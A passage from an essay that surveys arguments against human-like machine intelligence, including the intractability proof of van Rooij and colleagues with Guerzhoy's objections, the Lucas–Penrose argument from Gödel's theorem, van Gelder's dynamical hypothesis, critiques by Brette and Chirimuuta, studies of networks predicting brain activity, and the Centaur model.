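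- D is a probability distribution over pairs of situations and behaviours, and it represents what people do. Ingenia can draw as many pairs from it as time allows.
- The program, A, can be at most K bits long, which stands for the memory Ingenia can afford.

Ingenia succeeds if the learning method has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

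The left side is the probability that the program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Suppose that 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, so that guessing works 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and both terms are 1/n², a program that succeeds 25.01 per cent of the time is good enough, and the method needs to produce such a program in only one of every 10,000 attempts.

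The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real one must be at least as hard. A method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

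### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction: it shows that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem quickly could also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. That other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has no special connection with people. The solver can draw examples, each of which pairs an n-bit string x with a single bit y. The solver also gets a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

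1. Some fast program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to work out which case applies. The margin in the second case is negligible. For example, if n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the margin is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

Telling perfect predictability from noise can be hard, because a rule can be short and quick to run and still be extremely hard to recover from its outputs. Modern encryption depends on this. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

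The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour it calls for, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times to get many candidate programs.
4. Test every candidate on new examples and keep the most accurate.
5. If that candidate clearly beats guessing, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

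If a perfect program exists, at least a small share of M's runs will find a program that beats guessing, so running M enough times makes success almost certain. If no program beats guessing, M can't find one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and it is fast because M is fast. But on the usual assumption, no fast procedure can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so M cannot exist.

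Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole. They call today's systems "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them carefully.

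### Bright images and dark ones

In step 2, M has to work on whatever pattern the puzzle contains. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour. Such a method might be useless on other data, in which case it would fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

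The main text of the 2024 paper describes D as the distribution of what people do. Guerzhoy points out that the appendix instead requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The theorem holds with that requirement, but it then concerns learning every pattern that a fast program could follow. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, on standard assumptions, no fast method can do this.

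He shows the problem with a simple task. Suppose the situations are greyscale images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the right behaviour is to call an image dark if its average pixel value is below 128 and bright if it is above. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human, so one could replace "behaving like a person" with "sorting bright images from dark ones" throughout, and the same reasoning would show that nobody can feasibly learn to sort them.

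But sorting images by brightness is easy to learn. Take a learner that considers only rules of the form "call the image bright if its average brightness is above t". After it sees a dark image with an average of 120 and a bright one with an average of 134, t must lie between those numbers, and each further example can narrow the range. The same learner would fail if the labels came from an encryption formula instead. Learning to label images is therefore hard in the worst case, meaning that any fast method will fail on some sets of labels, but particular cases can still be easy.

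Hardness results in computer science are often of this kind. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples exactly. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check.) Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, note that this result concerns the worst case and does not make every practical case hard. Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights, partly because they can accept a good fit when they can't find an exact one.

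The brightness learner succeeds because of its inductive bias, an assumption built in before training that only average brightness matters. This lets it learn the task quickly but makes it useless for recognising cats. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than another across all possible problems, though for any particular computable function some good method exists. Convolutional networks have a bias that suits images, because they apply the same small detectors at every position, and this helped one of them win the ImageNet photograph classification contest in 2012. If the 2024 proof worked for human behaviour, it would rule out that success too.

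Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly obey a grammar. We do not know whether any learner we can build has a bias that suits all this structure. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a learner, but says that finding one has not, to his knowledge, been "proven to be mathematically impossible".

### Can the proof be repaired?

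The theorem does restrict D to distributions that a fast procedure can generate. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) defines a distribution as sampleable if some algorithm can turn random bits into outputs that follow it. The restriction makes the result stronger than one about arbitrary data. In the standard theory of learning, the learner must succeed even on distributions that nobody could feasibly sample from (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025). But sampleable distributions include scrambled data that no person would produce, so the restriction doesn't limit D to human behaviour.

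One could argue instead that some parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. With pencil and paper, people can carry out a vast range of algorithms, perhaps including some that scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the written working, and that the task may be unnatural if they don't. Nobody could predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, and few would call that a failure of intelligence. A simpler problem with the argument is that Ingenia's success condition averages over all situations, so a program could fail on every encrypted message and still comfortably beat guesswork.

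The low standard for success is a bigger problem for the argument than it first appears. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no machine could feasibly do even slightly better than chance in complex situations. Yet language models predict the next word of a human text far more often than chance would, even after passages thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this low standard and that rigorous tests show it. Such tests do find large differences between machines and people, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still beat chance. A defender could say that real situations are more complex than any text and that the computing resources needed explode only at larger sizes, but the theorem doesn't give a size at which this would happen.

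Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language. If that task were intractable for any physical process, our existence would be an extremely unlikely accident, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. The argument is suggestive at most, because a single success over billions of years is little evidence of how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, and evolution was not learning from samples of human behaviour.

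Children come closer to Ingenia's task, since they learn to speak and act like the people around them largely from examples. They presumably manage it because they are born with suitable inductive biases. The theorem does not rule out giving a machine such biases, though someone would have to find them.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, has since published Guerzhoy's reply. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without addressing his objection. They write: "Sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI." They accept that AI systems may predict or mimic people on well-defined tasks, and deny only that this could extend to human cognition in general.

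Van Rooij and colleagues also attack the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce general intelligence. They are right that nobody has a method that is guaranteed to succeed, and Guerzhoy agrees. He argues that they have not shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but he does not claim to have shown that it is learnable.

### Gödel's theorem and the argument from it

Lucas and Penrose's argument concerns what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory, so it does not depend on how hard learning is. It rests on the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 and which is about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough for a machine to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In its modern form, the theorem is that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic,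 there is some arithmetical statement such that the system can prove neither the statement nor its negation.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a claim such as "this is a proof of that formula" becomes a claim about whole numbers, which the system can express. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, which amounts to proving G's negation, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, which makes G true.

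Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that human mathematicians can establish. Its results are then those of some formal system F.
2. Human mathematical reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
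3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So mathematicians can establish something that the machine cannot prove, which contradicts step 1. No such machine exists.

As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose proposes that thought may be computation in some sense, though of a kind that no Turing machine can carry out. Penrose does not conclude that thought is beyond science.

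### Do mathematicians know that they are consistent?

The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians must also know that F is consistent, and F is by hypothesis a complete description of their own mathematical reasoning. Step 2 requires only that their reasoning is consistent, not that they know it is.

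By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If mathematicians were such a system, they could not prove their own consistency either, and as far as anyone can tell, they cannot. Being confident of their consistency does not prove it. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

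Mathematicians have good reasons to think that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and they accept the Gödel sentence for those axioms. But they wrote those axioms down and have studied them for more than a century. Nobody has seen a formal description of everything a mathematician could establish. If someone produced one, it might be too long and complicated for any mathematician to judge whether it was consistent.

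Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a related theorem that makes the extra assumption explicit. They consider an AI system that can answer a question or say "don't know". It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. People trust it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level only if it can solve every case for which a person has a proof. They show that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

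In the main example, the system has to judge whether a given program eventually stops on every input. The example uses a program, Q, that takes two inputs: another program P, and a supposed record T of the system's reasoning about P. Q first checks whether T is a genuine record that ends with the verdict "P always stops". If it isn't, Q stops at once. If it is, Q runs P on the pair (P, T), then gives a different output from P's.

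Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove that Q always stops, because Q only runs programs that the system has proved will stop. But the system itself cannot prove that Q always stops. If it could, someone could give Q its own text along with that proof, and Q would then have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible.

People do better than the system here because they assume the system is accurate, and they would have the same difficulty with a question about themselves. C. H. Whiteley made this point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, although the rest of us can see that it is true. This does not show that Lucas is a machine and we are not.

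Turing had already argued in 1947 that the theorems limit infallible machines, and that they do not settle how intelligent a machine can be if it can make mistakes. People make mistakes in mathematics and correct them later. A machine that does the same is still running a program, but all its assertions taken together need not be consistent, so step 2 fails for it.

In 1994 Penrose tried to strengthen the argument by having a mathematician suppose "I am F", where F is a formal system. If she is certain that she is sound, she can infer that F is sound, and that it stays sound when the supposition is added as an axiom to form a larger system, F′. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though, on the supposition, F′ captures everything she can work out. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that her certainty about her own soundness produces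 the contradiction, and would do so whether or not she is a machine. He seems to be right, which leaves Penrose without a reason to blame computation.

Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. Both could be true. Gödel favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. A computationalist can accept the second without conceding much, since it would be more surprising if people could in principle settle every question about whole numbers.

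### What AI proofs of open problems show

Penrose's view also suggests the testable claim that deep mathematical discovery draws on insight no program could have. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.

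The models behind the local smoothing proof run on ordinary digital computers, so a discovery of this kind does not need non-computable insight. The models did learn from human work, as mathematicians do, and a follower of Penrose might say that they drew on the human insight in it. But they combined that work by computation into a proof that people had failed to find for 35 years.

These results do not refute the intractability theorem, because proving a conjecture is different from behaving like a person. But they show that the theorem would settle little even if it held for human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" minds as if the two went together, but a machine can match or exceed people at mathematics without imitating them. Developers can also train a network by rewarding it for proofs that a checker accepts, which gives it information missing from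 Ingenia's samples of human behaviour.

The AI proofs do not affect the logical argument from Gödel's theorem. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms and rules, so whatever a machine proves in Lean is provable in a formal system. Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines could prove such things. Their argument is about a sentence that a given system cannot prove, so it cannot be refuted by adding to the theorems that the system does prove. Human mathematics does not support their argument either, because nearly everything that mathematicians publish also follows from standard axioms, and a machine confined to those axioms could in principle prove it too.

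## Is the brain a computer or some other kind of physical system?

Unlike Lucas and Penrose, who started from the limits of computers, other critics start from the brain and argue that it is a different kind of physical system. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for this in his 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", using a steam engine as his main example.

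### Two ways to govern a steam engine

The steam engines that drove factory machinery had to run at a steady speed, although the steam pressure and the load kept changing. Van Gelder first imagines how someone used to computers might design a speed regulator, or governor:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the throttle adjustment that would change it by that amount.
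4. Adjust the throttle and return to step 1.

This device computes by almost anyone's definition, because it stores numbers that stand for speed and pressure and operates on them in a fixed order.

James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, has no numbers and no steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage closes the throttle. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the throttle opens. The angle θ between the arms and the vertical obeys this equation:

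d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gear ratio (so nω is the speed of the spindle), g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction in the hinges. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the inward pull of gravity, and the third damps the swinging so that the arms settle. Arms half a metre long settle at about 60° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at about 69° when it turns 70 times. A second equation, which depends on the engine, gives the effect of the throttle on ω, so the angle and the speed affect each other all the time.

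Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor does not compute, because any division of its smooth motion into separate operations would be arbitrary. He also denied that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. The arms lag whenever the speed changes, so the two correspond neatly only when the system has settled. Scientists can describe how the angle and speed change together over time with equations, which makes the governor a dynamical system. Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis is that people are dynamical systems too, and that thinking is more like the governor's motion than like the steps of a Turing machine. One attraction is that such equations include real time, which matters in tasks like catching a ball, whereas a Turing machine's table gives only the order of its steps.

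Governors don't think, so the hypothesis needs examples from psychology. Scott Kelso found a good one by asking people to wag both index fingers. At low speeds people can keep up two patterns: the fingers can move inwards and outwards together (in phase), or both can move left and then right (antiphase). As people speed up, the antiphase pattern suddenly gives way to the other one, and it does not return as soon as they slow down. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this with one equation for φ, the difference in phase between the two fingers:

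dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The in-phase pattern (φ = 0) and the antiphase pattern (φ = 180°) are both stable as long as b is more than a quarter of a. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and once it drops below a quarter, the slightest disturbance to the antiphase pattern grows until the fingers are in phase. The model explains this switch without any instruction to change pattern, but it is less clear that planning a holiday works in the same way.

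### Replies to van Gelder

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objected that van Gelder used "computation" to mean only the manipulation of symbols. That let him count connectionist networks as non-computational, although connectionists disagree. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, for example, wrote about the complex dynamics of networks in a book called *The Computational Brain*. Eliasmith also thought the governor was a poor counterpart to the Turing machine. Turing defined an exact class of machines, so mathematicians can prove things about all of them. The governor is a single example, and van Gelder did not establish how a mind has to resemble it. Even van Gelder's main psychological example, a model of motivation and eating, came from researchers who described it as computational.

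William Bechtel defended representation in 1998, arguing that the angle of the governor's arms stands for the engine's speed. The arms are useful only because their angle varies with the speed and the throttle can respond to that angle, and an engineer would have to mention this to explain why the governor works. Van Gelder allowed that dynamical models of the mind might contain representations, such as states towards which a system tends to settle. Eliasmith asked why the governor's arms would not count as representations by such a generous standard.

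Bechtel seems right that Watt's governor represents the engine's speed, but a device can represent something without computing. The governor has to control steam, so it probably fails Piccinini's test of medium independence, as a heart does. That supports van Gelder's view that the governor doesn't compute, but it leaves open whether the brain is similar. Being able to describe the brain with differential equations doesn't settle this either, because engineers also use them to describe the voltages inside a laptop.

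Some of the networks used in deep learning are themselves dynamical systems. In a recurrent network, the units feed signals back to one another, and the activity xᵢ of each unit commonly follows an equation such as

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ) + uᵢ

The activity fades at a rate set by τ. An outside input u and signals from other units, weighted by the w's, raise or lower it. Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura proved in 1993 that, with enough units, a network like this can follow any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes for a limited time. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. But it means that someone can accept van Gelder's hypothesis and still expect a network to reproduce what minds do.

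The two kinds of description can also apply to the same system. Randall Beer and Paul Williams studied a simulated creature that was controlled by a small recurrent network and had to compare the sizes of two falling objects. In 2015 they analysed it both as a dynamical system and as an information processor, and found that each analysis helped to explain the other.

### Can continuous quantities do what digits can't?

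Van Gelder's governor raises the further possibility that a brain working with continuous quantities could solve problems that no digital machine can. Analog computers already work with such quantities. On a slide rule, the distance from 1 to each number is proportional to that number's logarithm, so putting the length for 2 end to end with the length for 3 gives the length for 6. In an electronic analog computer, the voltage on a capacitor rises at a rate proportional to the current flowing in, so it gives a running total of the current without any arithmetic.

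In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network with continuous activity can compute whatever a Turing machine can if its weights are fractions, and more if its weights can be any real numbers. A real-valued weight can have infinitely many exact digits, so it could store an infinite table of answers, such as whether each possible computer program eventually stops. No Turing machine can work that out for every program.

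The network reads the table by repeated doubling. For example, a weight of 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. Doubling it gives 1.25, and the 1 before the point is the first digit. Dropping that 1 and doubling again gives 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Another doubling gives 1, so the third digit is 1.

The network would need the exact value of such a weight, which nobody could calculate. Each doubling also doubles any error, so an error of one part in a thousand grows as large as the answer after about ten digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved more generally in 1998 that if a network's activities stay within fixed limits and are subject to any ordinary kind of noise, the network can recognise only patterns that a machine with finitely many states and no tape could recognise. Brains are noisy. For example, a signal arriving at a synapse in the cortex often fails to release any chemical transmitter.

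This limit is less severe than it sounds, because a real laptop also has finite memory and so finitely many states. But it removes the main reason to think that continuity lets the brain do things that no digital machine can. A digital simulation of a particular brain would probably drift away from the original as small errors grew. But the same brain would also drift from its original course if it were restarted from the same state with different noise, so a simulation only has to behave as that brain might have behaved.

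Analog methods can still save a great deal of energy and material. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta illustrates this in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) with the example of a person signalling with a forearm. Each signal carries one bit if the arm can only be up or down, and four bits if an observer can tell 16 angles apart, although the observer will then misread it more often. Rahul Sarpeshkar found the same trade-off when he compared electronic circuits in 1998. Analog circuits can use far less energy and fewer components, but digital ones cope much better with noise.

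### Brette on programs and codes

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, objects more generally to engineering concepts in brain science. In *The brain, in theory* (2026), he points out that nobody engineered the brain and proposes treating it as a self-organised, developing community of living cells.

In the chapter *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette argues that a computer is something a user can program, and that nobody programs a brain. Evolution doesn't, because natural selection works on random changes without a goal and the genome does not list the strengths of synapses. Learning does change synapses, but only through particular biological processes, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess. McCulloch and Pitts showed that someone who chooses the connections can make a network compute any logical function. Brette replies that a pile of transistors is not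 a computer, even though the right wiring would let it compute those functions too.

He also questions the distinction between a network's parameters and its variables. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, the activity of the cells changes as the model runs, while the connection weights stay fixed until the modeller changes them. A brain has no modeller, and its synapses change as part of the same living process as everything else in it. The connection weights that look like a program in the model are therefore just another changing quantity in the brain.

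In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) distinguishes laws from algorithms. Physiologists describe the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which a computer can solve in many small steps. The membrane doesn't carry out those steps, just as planets don't calculate their orbits.

His 2019 criticism of neural codes concerns what scientists can infer from a correlation. Suppose a cell fires faster as a sound moves to the left. A scientist who plays every sound at the same volume can work out the position from the firing rate and may say that the cell "encodes" it. But if the cell also fires faster for louder sounds, the scientist can do this only because the experiment held the volume constant, and the rest of the brain cannot tell from this cell alone whether the sound moved or got louder.

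Computationalists have a good answer to the argument about programs, since many computing systems are not programmable, including the bit-flipping Turing machine. Brette recognises that the debate is usually about whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer. Miłkowski argues in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey* that practically all the popular objections depend on uncharitable readings of the theory. Brette's point about laws is harder to dismiss as uncharitable. Anyone who thinks the brain runs algorithms has to identify their basic operations, and nobody has done this for thinking in general. A computationalist could instead claim that the brain is something like an analog computer, which obeys laws without following steps, but would still have to explain what makes its activity computation.

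The argument about parameters applies less neatly to deep learning, because training changes the weights according to a fixed rule, so they are changing quantities too. But developers choose the data and the measure of error, and they usually stop changing the weights before people use the model. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, contrasts this with animals, which learn over periods from seconds to years. It adds that attempts to let language models keep learning have damaged what the models learned first. Brette has therefore identified a practical difference between brains and most current networks, whether or not brains compute.

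Several cells together can resolve an ambiguity in one cell's code. If a second cell responds only to volume, its activity and the first cell's together could reveal the position. Experiments can test whether the brain uses this information, and some support the computationalist. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the researchers electrically stimulated cells that normally respond to motion in one direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often. The activity of those cells therefore affects the monkey's decision, rather than just correlating with the stimulus.

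### Chirimuuta on mistaking the model for the brain

Chirimuuta began her career building computer models of cells in the visual system, as she discusses in the interview *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026). In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that the brain is so complicated that neuroscientists can study it only by simplifying it drastically. A century ago, many of them tried to explain the whole brain in terms of reflexes such as the knee jerk. Later neuroscientists simplified it in another way, by comparing it to a computer, which allowed them to ignore most of the biology of nerve cells.

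She thinks this is good science as long as nobody forgets that it is a simplification. If physicists had studied only objects falling in a vacuum, she says, their results would not help explain why things float and glide. It is a mistake to assume that whatever a computational model leaves out plays no part in thinking.

Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, accepts that these models simplify but denies that this makes computation a mere analogy. A pocket calculator literally computes, yet describing it as adding any two numbers is also an idealisation, because it can handle only numbers up to a certain length. Similarly, the steps in a programmer's code may differ greatly from those the machine carries out, because other software reorders and rewrites them first.

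Chirimuuta replied that engineers build calculators to match a formal description, but brains did not evolve to match one. Engineers deliberately separate a digital computer's function from its material, whereas structure and function usually depend on each other in living things. Sprevak answered that animals face computational problems in trying to survive, and natural selection could have shaped their brains to solve them.

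Sprevak is right that a simplified description can be literally true at its own level. Whether one is true of the brain depends on how much the omitted details matter, and Chirimuuta's 2026 paper addresses this more directly. She calls what a system does "practically medium independent" if it meets two conditions. A formal description must account for everything the system is known to be able to do, and it must be feasible to implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She thinks brains fail this test, for the following reasons:

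1. Nervous systems are expensive to build and run, so evolution favoured cheap ways to signal.
2. The cheapest way is to use whatever physical and chemical properties the cells already have.
3. A system that does this depends on many details of its material.
4. Reproducing those details in a different material would take enormous resources.

Much of the brain's signalling is chemical and depends on the shapes of particular molecules. A brain runs on about 17 watts. A large computing cluster can use about 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much, though it can serve many people at once. Chirimuuta concludes that it is not feasible to build human-like general intelligence on digital hardware by copying what the brain does. She includes consciousness and understanding in "human-like", and does not rule out that networks could have an "alien" form of intelligence.

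The argument is a good reason to expect a detailed copy of a brain to require a lot of computation. The amount is unknown, and Chirimuuta says that someone still needs to estimate it. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second allows at most 100 operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, which would be far too few if the details of the chemistry matter. But brains keep working as cells die and body temperature varies, so they can't depend on every detail. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

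### Networks that predict brain activity

If a network without this chemistry can predict what the brain does, perhaps the chemistry matters less than Chirimuuta thinks. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, she describes how researchers use such results. They show that a network can do a task, such as recognising objects, and then explain the brain's ability to do it by the properties the brain and the network share.

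Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported an influential result of this kind in 2014. They showed 5,760 pictures to two monkeys and recorded neural activity at 168 sites in a high-level visual area. They had also trained a network to recognise objects, without using any brain data. Using the network's last layer, they predicted about half of the explainable variation in the neural responses, meaning the variation that recurs when a monkey sees the same pictures again.

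Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to language in 2021, testing 43 language models. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Record people's brain activity while they read sentences.
2. Give the same sentences to a language model and record the activity of its units.
3. Using most of the sentences, fit a formula that predicts each brain response as a weighted sum of the units' activity.
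4. Test the formula on the remaining sentences, and compare its accuracy with the best that the noise in the recordings allows.

On one set of brain scans, the best model reached nearly 100 per cent of that maximum, though scores were much lower for people listening to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity.

Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found a serious flaw in these results in 2024. Brain scans of sentences read close together resemble each other, partly because the signal changes slowly. The earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so neighbours from the same passage often appeared in both the training and test data. With that split, a formula based only on which sentences were close together in time predicted the scans better than the language models did. When Feghhi and colleagues kept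 whole passages together, sentence length, sentence position and simple word meanings accounted for most of what the best model had predicted in that dataset.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues produced stronger evidence in 2024. They used a language model's activity to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to new sentences, then chose sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses. In new participants, the sentences chosen for strong responses raised the response by about 86 per cent compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen for weak responses lowered it by about 98 per cent. Because the predictions held up so well on new data, they are not just a by-product of how the original data was split. But the experimenters controlled only which sentences people read, so the result does not show whether the brain processes them as the model does.

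These studies also bear on Pinker's point that networks need far more text than children do. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, predicted brain responses about as well as models trained on much more. This does not mean the model could use language as well as a ten-year-old.

Vision networks that predict brain activity can still classify images quite differently from people. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 96 per cent of the time, but a standard network did so only 22 per cent of the time. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that high prediction scores can hide such differences, because shape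 and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs. Larger networks have closed some of the gap, and by 2023 a Google network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87 per cent of the time.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues applied the same approach to behaviour. In 2025 they published Centaur, a language model with 70 billion weights that they had trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts covered about 60,000 people and more than ten million choices. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and decisions about whether to keep exploring or stick with a known reward. In this further training, the model learned to predict only the parts of the transcripts that recorded people's choices.

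Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from training. Its average error, measured the same way as a language model's in predicting the next word, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists designed for these tasks. That is like giving the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent instead of 57 per cent. Centaur also predicted choices in new versions of some tasks, including one with an extra option and one with a different cover story.

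Critics found that Centaur often got its answers in ways that people don't, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these findings. Centaur often still matched people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, so it may rely on patterns in the choices instead of what the task means. Small changes in wording that altered the task for people did not always alter it for the model. Bowers and colleagues also reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people usually manage about seven.

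Richardson and colleagues also report an attempt to train a model directly on measures of how people work through tasks. The model became more like people on the tasks it was trained on but improved little on new ones. They conclude that Centaur is at most "weakly equivalent" to human thought. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Pylyshyn, who introduced the distinction, reserved "strong equivalence" for systems that also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations.

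Van Gelder's two governors illustrate why prediction alone cannot establish strong equivalence. Suppose engineers fitted one to each of two identical engines and recorded both under the same slowly changing load. A simple formula could then predict the angle of Watt's arms almost perfectly from the speed stored in the computational governor. The prediction would be good evidence that both devices respond to the engine's speed, but it would not show that only one of them follows a list of steps. To find that out, the engineers would have to interfere with the devices, for example by interrupting the computational governor between its measurement and its adjustment. Salzman and colleagues interfered with the monkeys' brains in this way, but most comparisons between networks and brains have only measured how well one predicts the other.

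## Are living minds too open-ended to be modelled or learned?

Watt's governor is a dynamical system, but engineers can predict what it will do. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that people are dynamical systems of a kind that nobody can model, and that general intelligence in machines is therefore impossible. They made this argument in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. To meet their standard for general intelligence, a machine would have to be able to replace people at complex work in natural surroundings, including physical tasks.

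The argument is that a computer runs an algorithm, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model, so a computer, however fast, can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can supply an adequate model of it. Explicit equations are enough for what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, such as a simple engineered device, but not for complex systems, such as cells, brains, markets and the weather. The parts of a complex system change and take on new roles, energy keeps flowing in from outside, the boundary with the surroundings shifts, and small differences at the start grow into large ones. The book lists seven such features and says living things have all of them. Of the seven, a lack of ergodicity matters most for machine learning.

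### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows.

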